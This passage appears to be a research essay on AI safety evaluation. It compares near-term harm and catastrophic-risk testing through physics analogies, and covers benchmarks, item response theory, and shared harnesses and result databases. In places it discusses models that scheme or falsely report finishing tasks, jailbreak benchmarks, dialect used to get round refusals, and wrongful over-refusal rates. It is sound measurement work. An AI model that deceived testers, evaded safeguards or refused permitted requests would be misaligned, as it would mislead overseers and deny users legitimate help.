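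The two new experiments were also less independent of each other than their locations suggest. The same company grew both sets of crystals from similar powder, so a property of those crystals that hid the signal could have misled both teams. Their analyses were more independent because they used different statistical methods. Before combining their results, the teams confirmed that both methods gave nearly the same answer. They also tested the joint analysis on thousands of simulated experiments, some containing a signal as large as DAMA's, and recovered the signal's size almost exactly. Both teams publish their processed data, and *Search for Annual Modulation in Combined ANAIS 112 and COSINE 100 Data* (2025) has reanalysed the results with another method.

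### Weber and the experimenter's regress

In the 1970s, physicists had a similar argument about whether gravitational wave detectors were comparable. Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time that come from violent events such as the merger of two black holes. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect them with aluminium cylinders two metres long, which a passing wave should set vibrating. His sensors were meant to register a change in length smaller than the width of a proton. According to *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016), he announced in 1969 that detectors about 1,000 km apart had responded together on 17 occasions. At that distance, a local disturbance such as a passing lorry could not have affected both.

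Other groups built detectors and did not find Weber's waves. *Gravitation radiation observations* (2017) describes a detector similar to Weber's, built by Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM. In six months it recorded one pulse, which was probably noise. But a detector may record nothing either because there are no waves or because it isn't sensitive enough to detect them.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed scientists on both sides, called this problem the experimenter's regress. *Experimenter's Regress* (Voleti, 2021) quotes him as saying that physicists cannot know they have built a good detector until they have "obtained the correct outcome". Here the correct outcome was in dispute, because whether a good detector would find gravitational waves depended on whether they were reaching the Earth in the numbers Weber claimed. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Collins concluded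 that replication cannot be an objective test of a scientific claim, and that scientists stop the regress by relying on skills they absorb from their own community.

Calibration can help settle a dispute between rival detectors. Weber's critics gave their cylinders small electrical pushes of known strength to check whether the detectors registered them. Their method of analysis picked up these pushes better than Weber's did. Weber accepted this but replied that real gravitational waves might have a different shape, to which his method was better suited. His objection was logically sound, because a calibration shows only that a detector responds to the calibrating signal, and someone still has to argue that the unknown signal would be similar.

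But the critics had other evidence. Some of them tried Weber's preferred method on their own recordings and still found nothing. Weber also claimed that his events matched those in a detector run by another physicist, David Douglass, but he had confused two time zones, and the supposedly simultaneous events had happened about four hours apart. He had therefore found a signal where none could exist. The critics could show this only by comparing the two sets of recordings, and a separate detector would not have revealed it.

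*Relativistic Lighthouses* (2014) recounts the long debate that followed between Collins and the philosopher Allan Franklin. Franklin thought physicists had rejected Weber's claim on rational grounds, whereas Collins stressed relations within their community. Franklin has the stronger case on the outcome, since several kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion. But Collins identified a real weakness in any single test of something nobody has reliably observed.

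Tests for hidden misbehaviour in AI models have this weakness. If a test finds no sign that a model is scheming, the model may be honest or the test may be poor. If the test does find signs, a critic can say that the testers' prompts produced them. Testers can calibrate the test by training a model to have a known fault and checking whether the test detects it. Weber's objection applies here, because a planted fault may look different from one that developed by itself. Near-term harm researchers have an easier task when they can compare a test's results with recorded harms, such as the wrongful rejection of job applicants.

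### How LIGO and Virgo pool their data

Later gravitational wave researchers used lasers instead of cylinders. LIGO has two detectors in the United States, and Virgo has one in Italy. They could have raced each other to the first discovery. Instead they signed an agreement in 2007, which GEO600's *LIGO and Virgo join their forces in search for gravitational waves* describes as their first to involve full data sharing. It had three main features:

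- **Access.** Sharing would begin only once the detectors were sensitive enough, and ran for enough of the time, to contribute significantly to a joint search. Neither side had to hand over its data for little in return.
- **Publication.** LIGO (2019) and Virgo later set out common rules for analysing data and announcing results. The rules cover any first statement of a finding in astrophysics, cosmology or fundamental physics. The 2016 paper that announced the first detection carried the names of both collaborations, although Virgo had been switched off for upgrades when the wave arrived.
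- **New members.** When LIGO and Virgo renewed the agreement in 2014, they promised to work in a spirit of "teamwork, not competition" and to remain open to new partners. Japan's KAGRA joined in 2019, as NAOJ's *Three gravitational-wave detectors sign agreement to begin joint observation* (2019) reports.

The partners had good scientific reasons to share data. A real gravitational wave should reach all the detectors within a few hundredths of a second, while most noise is local, and small differences in arrival time help locate the wave's source. In August 2017, the two LIGO detectors alone could place one source only within 1,160 square degrees of sky. Adding Virgo's data cut this to 60 square degrees, because Virgo was a separate instrument far from the other two.

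Pooling could have weakened the checks between the groups, since nobody was left outside to doubt a joint result. The collaborations dealt with this partly by testing themselves. In September 2010 a few members secretly put a false signal into the detectors. The others found it and prepared a paper on it, and learned only in March 2011 that it was fake. LIGO also releases data to the public. In 2017 physicists in Copenhagen used the data to argue that noise in the two LIGO detectors was suspiciously similar. Other researchers outside the collaborations then reanalysed the data and confirmed the detection, which nobody can do for DAMA's signal.

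### Two detectors on one accelerator

ATLAS and CMS are deliberately separate experiments that both study proton collisions in the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They sit on opposite sides of the ring and use different magnets and materials to measure the resulting particles. Each has its own collaboration of several thousand people. The teams generally keep new results from each other until they are ready to announce them, so that neither adjusts its analysis to match the other's.

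In July 2012 ATLAS and CMS both announced a new particle, the Higgs boson, each with a significance of about five standard deviations. ATLAS measured its mass as 126.0 gigaelectronvolts and CMS as 125.3, which agree within their margins of error. A loose cable or a programming mistake in one experiment would be very unlikely to produce the same signal in the other. In 2015, after their separate results had agreed, the teams combined their data to measure the mass more precisely.

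Independent detectors do not protect against every error. In December 2015 both teams reported a slight excess of pairs of photons at an energy of about 750 GeV. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what new particle it might be. By August 2016 the excess had disappeared as more data came in. It had been a chance fluctuation that looked more convincing than it was because the two detectors roughly agreed. The experiments also share the accelerator and much of the software that simulates collisions, so an error in that software could affect both.

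### Which layer to share

Each of these groups shared some layers of its work and kept others separate.

| Groups | Shared | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| DAMA and the teams that tested its claim | The type of material and published results | Crystals, detectors and sites; DAMA's data stayed private |
| ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100 | Crystal supplier and, later, data | Detectors, sites and first analyses |
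| LIGO and Virgo | Data, analysis and publication | Detectors and sites |
| ATLAS and CMS | Accelerator and some simulation software | Detectors and first analyses |

Two groups cannot check a component by comparing their results if both results depend on it. ATLAS can catch a fault in CMS's detector, but it may well miss one in the simulation software that both use. An AI test also has several components: the model, the prompts, the harness that runs them, the scoring rule, and the interpretation of the scores. Two communities could share access to a model and still write their own prompts and scoring rules, much as ATLAS and CMS share an accelerator but use separate detectors.

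Sharing the model makes independent tests more useful. Xenon experiments could not refute DAMA on their own because they used a different material. Outside testers have the same problem if they get a different version of a model or different settings, because the company can blame any conflicting result on the difference. When a company tests an unreleased model and lets nobody else examine it, outsiders are in roughly the same position as DAMA's rivals. If the company later withdraws the model without keeping a copy, nobody can repeat the test.

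If both communities share the test itself, an error in it may look like agreement. Suppose they use a harness that counts any answer containing "I can't" as a refusal. A model might write "I can't recommend this, but here is how to do it" and then give full instructions. Near-term harm researchers would conclude that it refuses to help stalkers, and catastrophic risk researchers that it refuses to help poisoners. Both would be wrong for the same reason, and each result would seem to support the other. RSS looked for mistakes in UAH's temperature record because it had a conflicting figure to explain, but researchers sharing a harness would not have one.

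Suppose a test misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time. Two tests that fail for unrelated reasons will both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Two groups that shared a single test would lose that extra protection and miss the fault 20% of the time. Partial overlap also reduces protection. If a quarter of each test's misses come from a component they share, both tests will miss the fault about 7% of the time.

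The best argument for a single test is that duplication is expensive. ATLAS and CMS each cost roughly half a billion Swiss francs to build, and small research groups may be unable to afford even a second harness. A shared program also has more users who might notice its faults. But a second scoring rule costs very little compared with a second particle detector. If the testers keep all the model's answers, another team can rescore them without access to the model. Rescoring would expose the mistake about refusals, but another team could discover a badly chosen set of prompts only by writing its own.

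## Do tests for present harms and catastrophic risks measure the same things?

Both communities could use the same saved answers from a model, but they would usually calculate different things from them. A result that is useful to one community may be of little use to the other.

### What the tests measure

Most tests of AI systems measure one of five things:

| What researchers measure | Example question | Typical result |
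|---|---|---|
| Average behaviour | How often does the model refuse harmless requests? | A percentage |
| Gap between groups | Does it refuse speakers of one dialect more than others? | The difference between two percentages |
| Worst-case failure | Can an attacker get bomb-making instructions from it? | A successful attack, or none after a stated amount of effort |
| Dangerous capability | Could it help a novice make a pathogen? | How much of a hard task someone completes with its help |
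| Effects after deployment | Did people lose jobs or benefits because of it? | Records of what happened to them |

Near-term harm researchers concentrate on gaps between groups and effects after deployment, while catastrophic risk researchers concentrate on worst-case failures and dangerous capabilities, though both use averages. Some near-term harm researchers also look for worst-case failures, such as a privacy researcher who tries to extract one patient's medical history from a model.

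A model's capabilities can differ from its behaviour. A model that refuses every question about viruses does well on a test of refusals, but it may still know the answers. Someone who gets around the refusals, or steals the model, could use that knowledge. Refusal tests therefore can't replace capability tests.

Researchers also can't learn what a system does to people just by reading its answers. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context, according to figures cited in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

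Researchers can still describe very different tests in the same terms. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) uses seven dimensions: setting, task type, input source, interaction style, duration, metric type and scoring method. The paper applies them to a hypothetical fairness test and three real tests of biological threats. A shared results repository could record the same dimensions for each test, so that researchers could check whether two tests were comparable before comparing their scores.

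### One dataset, two questions

In this example with invented numbers, testers run 3,000 independent conversations in which simulated users ask a model for something harmless. Half the users write in dialect A and half in dialect B. The testers record whether the model wrongly refuses and whether it does anything dangerous, such as volunteering a recipe for poison. The model never does anything dangerous, but it wrongly refuses 150 of the 1,500 users of dialect A (10%) and 180 of the 1,500 users of dialect B (12%).

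A clean record does not mean that the rate of dangerous failures is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 conversations is (1 − p)^3,000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

This bound could still be too high, because at a million conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 dangerous failures daily. The testers would need about three million conversations without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

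The gap in wrongful refusals is two percentage points, with a standard error of:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,500 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0114, or 1.14 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −0.2 to 4.2 points. The model may treat the two dialects equally, or it may refuse users of dialect B considerably more often. If the real gap is two points, the testers would need about 3,800 conversations in each dialect for an 80% chance of detecting it.

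The same dataset therefore shows that the rate of dangerous failures is at most a tenth of a percentage point, but leaves a range of more than four points for the gap. Whether either estimate is precise enough depends on the harm, since an error of a tenth of a point is small in a study of rude replies but large in a study of mass poisoning.

Neither figure limits what a determined attacker could find. The 0.1% bound applies only to conversations like those in the sample, and an attacker would look for unusual ones, improve whatever nearly worked and reuse whatever succeeded. There could be a prompt that defeats the model every time but that no ordinary user would ever type. Catastrophic risk researchers would therefore need red-teaming as well as the 3,000 conversations, whereas near-term harm researchers would mainly need more conversations. Both would also have to check that the conversations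 were independent. If the testers had written 30 prompts and made 100 slight variations of each, they would have much less evidence than 3,000 independent conversations would provide.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that stating the user's identity in a prompt changed how often models refused, and that they refused users who said they were Black more often. This penalty shrank to 0.6% when the prompt used African American English. The dialect also made models less likely to refuse sensitive requests, including political ones. A near-term harm researcher would see unequal access in these results, while a catastrophic risk researcher might see a way around a model's safeguards.

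### What do eight safety benchmarks measure?

Two benchmarks with different names may measure much the same behaviour. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues looked for such overlaps in eight safety benchmarks. They put the benchmarks' 5,255 questions and requests, or "items", to as many as 192 language models.

Item response theory comes from the design of exams. An ordinary exam score treats all questions alike, although some are harder than others and some are better at separating strong candidates from weak ones. The theory estimates these properties along with each candidate's ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this formula for the chance that a model passes an item:

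P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it passes 88% of the time when a is 2, but only 62% of the time when a is 0.5.

"Ability" is a slightly misleading word, since it means only a tendency to respond as the benchmark's designers wanted. The desired response is a refusal on most of the harmful-request benchmarks, but on OR-Bench-Hard it is an answer to a harmless request that looks harmful.

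The researchers estimated a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying tendencies that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. Among the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | What scores the answers |
|---|---|---|
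| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard pointing the opposite way | A large language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A specialised scoring model |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

The factors match the scoring methods exactly, which may be a coincidence but is a reason for caution. AdvBench is grouped with a health benchmark that also relies on set phrases, although its harmful requests, which a model should refuse, seem closer to HarmBench. The "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect how phrase-matching programs misread answers. Anyone with the saved answers could test this by scoring them all with the same judge. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the factor names summarise patterns in the scores, and that they can't clearly tell from their data whether there are two factors or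 three.

The evidence for a conflict within refusal strictness is stronger, because all four of its benchmarks use language models as judges. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so they rank models in much the same order. Both correlated strongly and negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. If most benchmarks in an average safety score reward refusals, a developer could therefore raise the score by making a model refuse more of everything.

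This trade-off does not appear in every set of models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available models and found a correlation of −0.03 between wrongful refusals and harmful answers. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.46 and 0.40, but that range excludes a trade-off as strong as the one in the larger study. The two studies used different models and mostly different prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas also included some weak models that made both kinds of error, which would hide a trade-off among the better ones.

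The eight benchmarks leave out much of what each community studies. None of them measures gaps between groups, loss of privacy or effects on people after deployment. They also don't test whether a model could give real help to someone making a weapon, would resist correction or secretly pursues goals of its own. Factor analysis can't reveal a tendency that no item tests, so the three factors describe these benchmarks and not AI safety as a whole. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies the same theory to six benchmarks, covers one area missing from the larger study, help with biological weapons.

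### Can a shorter test serve both communities?

Item response theory can make testing much cheaper. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the three factors with 75 items, less than 2% of the full set. For several individual benchmarks, about ten items were enough when a program chose each one based on the model's earlier answers. Small research groups could benefit most from these savings.

However, the items that best distinguish models aren't always the ones that matter most. The researchers dropped any item on which all the models got the same result, because it could not help rank them. That rule would remove a question to which every model gave dangerous medical advice, even though the answers could harm patients. A short test also contains too few items to measure a small gap between groups or a rare failure, so both communities would still need the full collection.

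The estimates can be unstable. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that statisticians developed the standard methods for human exams, which may have thousands of candidates, while AI studies typically have many questions and relatively few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this instability when they fitted their formula to half the models and checked the 25 most discriminating items on the other half. On AdvBench, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. An adjustment that discouraged extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

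Both communities could also use answers to individual test items to check whether they had tested the same model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared new answers from 16 online services with earlier answers from known models and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models.

### Do safety scores just follow general ability?

Even if two safety benchmarks rank models similarly, both may simply give higher scores to more capable models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Safetywashing*, when language models were much weaker than they are now. The title is their term for presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk.

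They first gave each model a general capability score, based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. To combine the tests, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which models differ most. For the 26 chat models in the study, this score captured 71% of the variation in test results. They then calculated its correlation with the scores on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the most capable models were also the safest according to that benchmark, and −1 means they were the least safe.

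| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less preference for stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attacks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Does not guess from stereotypes when facts are missing | −0.37 |
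| WMDP | Lacks knowledge that would help with weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The bias tests and the weapons tests evidently measured different things. More capable models knew much more that could help an attacker, but they were not consistently more or less biased. A developer who averaged the two kinds of score might see the average fall as a model learned more biology and wrongly conclude that the model had become more biased.

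Two parts of one benchmark can differ just as much. BBQ also has questions that supply the missing facts, so a model can answer them by reading carefully. Scores on those questions correlated with capability at 0.77. Ren and colleagues complain that some developers reported these scores as evidence of safety, although BBQ's creators had included the questions only for comparison.

The weaker correlations are uncertain, because a figure such as −0.37 could arise by chance in a sample of 26 models. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since a test with random scores would have one too.

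Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to work on problems that greater capability won't solve. That is a sensible way to choose research on future models, but it is less useful for deciding whether a hospital or benefits office should use a model today. If a model misreads a form and someone loses a benefit, the model's incompetence has harmed that person, even if next year's model will read better. Near-term harm researchers therefore have reason to keep some benchmarks that Ren and colleagues would discourage.

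### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. It is hard to establish for ideas such as bias or harmlessness, because researchers can't observe them directly and often disagree about what they mean.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues asked 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just over half the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Most of the others would presumably have reported the two-point gap between dialects in the invented example without warning that it might be due to chance.

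The review covers papers published up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It may therefore be a poor guide to dangerous-capability tests, many of which come from companies and third-party evaluators.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard ways psychologists check a test's validity by comparing it with other tests. Convergent validity means that tests of the same thing give similar results, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do. Discriminant validity means that tests of different things give distinguishable results. If TruthfulQA is meant to measure honesty, it does badly on this second check, because its scores closely tracked general capability. Neither check is conclusive, since two benchmarks may agree only because they use the same faulty scoring program.

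In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a more thorough approach from the social sciences. They divide measurement into four levels and illustrate them using the example of text that demeans social groups. The right-hand column below adds an example for catastrophic risk.

| Level | Demeaning text | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Everything people mean by demeaning a group | Everything people mean by a model deceiving its users |
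| Explicit definition | A list of patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or diseases | The model reports that it finished a task when its own log shows that it did not |
| Instrument | Instructions for people who count the patterns | A program that compares reports with logs |
| Measurement | The number of patterns in each answer | The share of reports that are false |

AI researchers often build a test for a broad concept without first defining the concept precisely. Wallach and colleagues give CrowS-Pairs as an example. Its creators defined stereotypes only loosely, so the workers who helped build it had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counted as one. The benchmark's low correlation with capability might therefore reflect inconsistent items as well as a distinct kind of bias.

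More people can question a definition when it is explicit. Without knowing how the scoring software works, someone with a disability could object that the list of demeaning patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational". A critic of scheming research could object that a model that gives a false report may have misread its own log rather than lied. Both objections concern the definition, so a more accurate count would not answer them. The two communities could therefore keep their own definitions and still check each other's instruments for mistakes.

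Some people from both sides already agree on much of this. Weidinger and colleagues include Margaret Mitchell, who criticised the pause letter, as well as researchers from Google DeepMind and the AI company Anthropic. They want a science of evaluation modelled on fields such as medicine and car safety, and draw three lessons from them:

- **Measure what happens in real use.** Regulators test vaccines before approval but keep collecting reports afterwards. In the United States, such reports helped reveal heart inflammation in some people after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a change in dosage advice for young males.
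- **Keep revising the measures.** Car safety once meant mainly the driver's behaviour. It later came to include how well a car protects its occupants, and then pedestrians and cyclists.
- **Pay for institutions.** Long experiments and regular inspections need permanent organisations with money and staff.

Measuring what happens in real use is harder for catastrophic risks because there are no past cases to compare with a test's results. Catastrophic risk researchers can check parts of a prediction, such as whether a model that deceives testers also deceives ordinary users, but they still have to argue that the smaller failure would lead to a catastrophe.

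### Would a joint benchmark work?

Roytburg and Miller propose a joint benchmark that would treat alignment as "a unified property". For example, a model might have to both resist jailbreaking and meet limits on unequal treatment of groups.

In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) present MiJaBench, a benchmark of 43,961 attempts in English and Portuguese to make a model produce hateful text about 16 minority groups. They used the same attack strategies for every group, so that differences in the results would show how well a model protects each one. An earlier study, *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), includes a simple example of uneven protection, in which a model refused to produce stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French.

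Brito and colleagues report both the share of attacks that a model blocked and how much this share varied between groups. Three of their 14 models had these results in English:

| Model | Attacks blocked | Variation between groups (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 2% | 0.4 points |
| Qwen-3 32B | 16% | 6.2 points |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 36% | 5.9 points |

If the benchmark measured only equality, the smallest Qwen model would score best, because its protection is equally poor for every group. Measuring only the overall share of attacks blocked would hide the larger Qwen model's uneven protection: it stopped 31% of attacks on Black people but only 7% of those on people with mental disabilities and 8% of those on people with physical disabilities.

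Brito and colleagues say that protection for disabled people "stagnated" as the Qwen models grew, although it did improve. The smallest model blocked about 2% of attacks on every group. The larger one blocked more attacks on disabled people, but the increase was much smaller than for other groups. Readers may disagree about whether that is progress, and to judge it they need both the change in protection for disabled people and the gap between groups.

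A model that refused every message would score perfectly on both measures, because it would block every attack and treat all groups equally. It would also get a perfect score on the benchmark that Roytburg and Miller describe, unless the fairness limits covered harmless requests too. Brito and colleagues acknowledge that MiJaBench has no harmless prompts, which makes one of their most hopeful results hard to interpret. When they trained a small model to refuse attacks on other groups, the share of attacks on Native Americans that it blocked rose from about 32% to 73%. The model may have learned to recognize hateful text in general, or just become more likely to refuse any request.

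Al Hasan and Biswas show what the missing measurement would add. On OR-Bench, they recorded these failure rates:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers to toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama-3-8B's two failure rates average 5.7%. A model with the two rates reversed would have the same average, but it would rarely inconvenience anyone and would give harmful answers to one in nine toxic requests. Ai2, a research institute, found a similar problem in the WildJailbreak benchmark. The benchmark's harmful prompts mainly tested safety, while its harmless ones were more closely related to general reasoning, and a single average hid the difference.

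Models also wrongly refuse prompts about some groups more often than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. In one case, a related model refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. A joint benchmark should therefore report both wrongful refusals and successful attacks for each group. It would also need more than one judge, because the two language models that scored the answers for Al Hasan and Biswas largely agreed about wrongful refusals but often disagreed about harmful answers.

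Any single score also requires someone to decide how much extra discrimination would cancel out a one-point improvement in resistance to jailbreaking, and the two communities disagree about this. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical, and that researchers should state whose values they are measuring. One can accept this advice without accepting their broader claims about ethics. Setting a minimum for each measure, as Roytburg and Miller seem to intend, avoids averaging but still requires someone to choose the minimums.

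A regulator or buyer may reasonably want a simple answer, and can get one from separate scores by applying their own weights or minimums. Nobody can work out the separate scores if researchers publish only a combined one. Researchers should still run both kinds of test on the same model, as Roytburg and Miller propose, but they don't need a joint score to do so.

The tests would also have to cover more than hate speech. An attack that fails to get hate speech from a model may still work when the request is about a pathogen. Researchers could use matching sets of prompts that combine each attack method with hateful, weapons-related and harmless requests, and vary the user's dialect or stated identity. For hate speech, MiJaBench already has about 2,000 prompts per group in each language, enough to measure a block rate of 8% to within about 1.2 percentage points. Judging weapons-related answers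 may require specialists, so a test of that size could be too expensive to repeat for every group.

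## Which benchmarks and test software do both already use?

The two communities share more of the technical parts of evaluation than of the parts that involve judgement, because researchers can run tests on the same software without deciding how to weigh discrimination against weapons risk. They use some of the same test harnesses and are starting to store results in a common format. They also share some test questions, though fewer than benchmark titles containing the word "safety" might suggest. They rarely combine scores in the same way, and they have no common threshold for acting on a bad result.

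### Test harnesses

In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, released Inspect, free software for testing models. To build a test in Inspect, a researcher supplies a dataset of prompts, a "solver" that sets out the steps the model goes through, and a scorer that marks the result. None of these parts is specific to one kind of harm. For a bias test, the dataset might contain pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and the scorer would record each decision. For a dangerous-capability test, the solver might give the model hacking tools and a practice network, and the scorer would check whether the model had reached a hidden file.

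*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists Inspect, lm-eval-harness and Stanford University's HELM as three widely used harnesses. Inspect's logs suit tests of AI agents, which take many steps and use other programs, because the logs can include every tool the model used and the limits on its time or computing. HELM is the clearest case of one harness serving both communities, since Stanford has used it to run the stereotype test BBQ and the harmful requests in HarmBench on the same models. Outside both communities, contributors to Drupal, free software for building websites, have proposed organising their own AI tests in the same way as Inspect.

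Scores on a shared benchmark may not be comparable if people run it on different harnesses. One model, LLaMA 65B, scored 63.7 on the general knowledge test MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen harnesses and says that scores on nominally identical tests can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. A difference of that size would exceed most gaps between dialects or ethnic groups. It could also make a model look much more or less dangerous than it is.

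### A common format for results

Every Eval Ever is a standard format for test results and a public database of them. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, which grew out of a 2024 workshop on how to evaluate evaluations. The coalition's *Introducing Evaluation Cards* lists the coalition's hosts as the University of Edinburgh, the AI company Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI. About 150 researchers, including benchmark designers and governance specialists, commented on the format.

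Each record covers one run of a test on one model. It has five parts:

- who ran the test, and whether they also built the model
- which model they tested, and how they reached it
- the settings they used, such as the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are
- the scores and how to read them
- optionally, every prompt and every answer

Few researchers would retype old results into a new format, so the coalition wrote converters that automatically translate logs from Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research reports that rerunning those tests could cost up to $370,000.

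Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records because requiring complete ones would have excluded most existing results. About 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and papers often leave out the settings used. As a result, 98% of the results do not identify the service or software that ran the model. Keeping them is still reasonable because readers can see what information is missing. If two records conflict, the database keeps both.

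The format has already helped to find mistakes. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared their answers with HELM's official ones, item by item. On one reasoning test, the official answers from the model Pythia were all blank and scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave real but poor answers. A reader who saw only the average score would have concluded that Pythia was bad at reasoning. On a safety test that passes any answer that isn't harmful, blank answers would have made it look perfectly safe.

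So far, however, the database mostly contains tests that belong to neither community. The 25 benchmarks with the most results mainly cover subjects such as science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Two, both versions of RewardBench, have a section on safety, but none of the 25 is mainly about bias or dangerous capabilities.

### What a shared record loses

The Every Eval Ever format can misrepresent bias results from BBQ, which produces an accuracy score and a bias score. The bias score is positive if the model's answers tend to follow stereotypes and negative if they tend to go against them, so the best value is zero. Every Eval Ever can store both scores, but it labels each one by whether lower is better, and neither option is right for the bias score. If a contributor chose "lower is better", a model whose answers were strongly biased against stereotypes would appear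 to beat an unbiased one.

Individual answers also lose some detail. The HELM converter normally scores each answer by whether it matches the correct one, so a mistake that follows a stereotype looks the same as one that goes against it. If the contributor uploads the questions and answers, a researcher could match them with the original BBQ dataset, find out which group each question was about, and recalculate the bias score.

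Recording a dangerous-capability result loses different information. Suppose testers use Inspect to give a model 50 attempts at breaking into a practice network, and it succeeds once. The main record would show a success rate of 2%, which looks low, although the one success may be what matters. The contributor would again have to say whether lower is better. A catastrophic risk researcher would say yes, while a company that wanted a model to test its own defences would say no. A shared repository should not force contributors to choose, and a neutral label such as "higher means more successful attacks" would avoid this.

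The single success is also hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the testers made. They may have spent an afternoon or three months improving their prompts, and the company may have removed the model's usual refusals for the test. The standard fields cover the model and its settings, so the contributor would have to explain these circumstances in the notes. The full transcript would let other researchers check that the success was real, but the testers might not upload it because it could also teach someone how to carry out the attack.

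When one converter finds no numerical score for an item in an lm-eval-harness log, it enters a zero and marks the answer as wrong. In a test of weapons knowledge, missing data would then look like a lack of knowledge, which could make a dangerous model look safer. It would be better to leave the score blank.

Some evidence would not fit the format. For example, a list of people who wrongly lost benefits because of a model describes what happened after deployment, not a test run. Near-term harm researchers would need another database for such evidence.

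### Evaluation Cards

The same coalition has built a website that helps people read these records. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site combines results from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models. The site flags four kinds of problem: missing settings, poor documentation, results that come only from the developer, and scores that are not comparable. It offers technical details for researchers and a plain-language summary for policymakers. Because the site sets no grades or pass marks, the two communities can use it without agreeing on how safe a model should be.

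Reuel and colleagues analysed about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer* gives a later count on the site, in which 78% of 134,652 such combinations had an undisclosed setting. Some of that improvement may come from adding better-documented tests rather than from changes in how people report.

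Independent checks are also rare. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks. Different organisations had reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold. If the two communities tested the same models and recorded their settings, they could supply many of the missing second results.

### Test items

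*HELM Safety* was an early attempt to put tests from both communities into one suite. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, ran five existing benchmarks on 24 models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Items |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Resistance to attacks that people wrote, some with a model's help | 38,961 |
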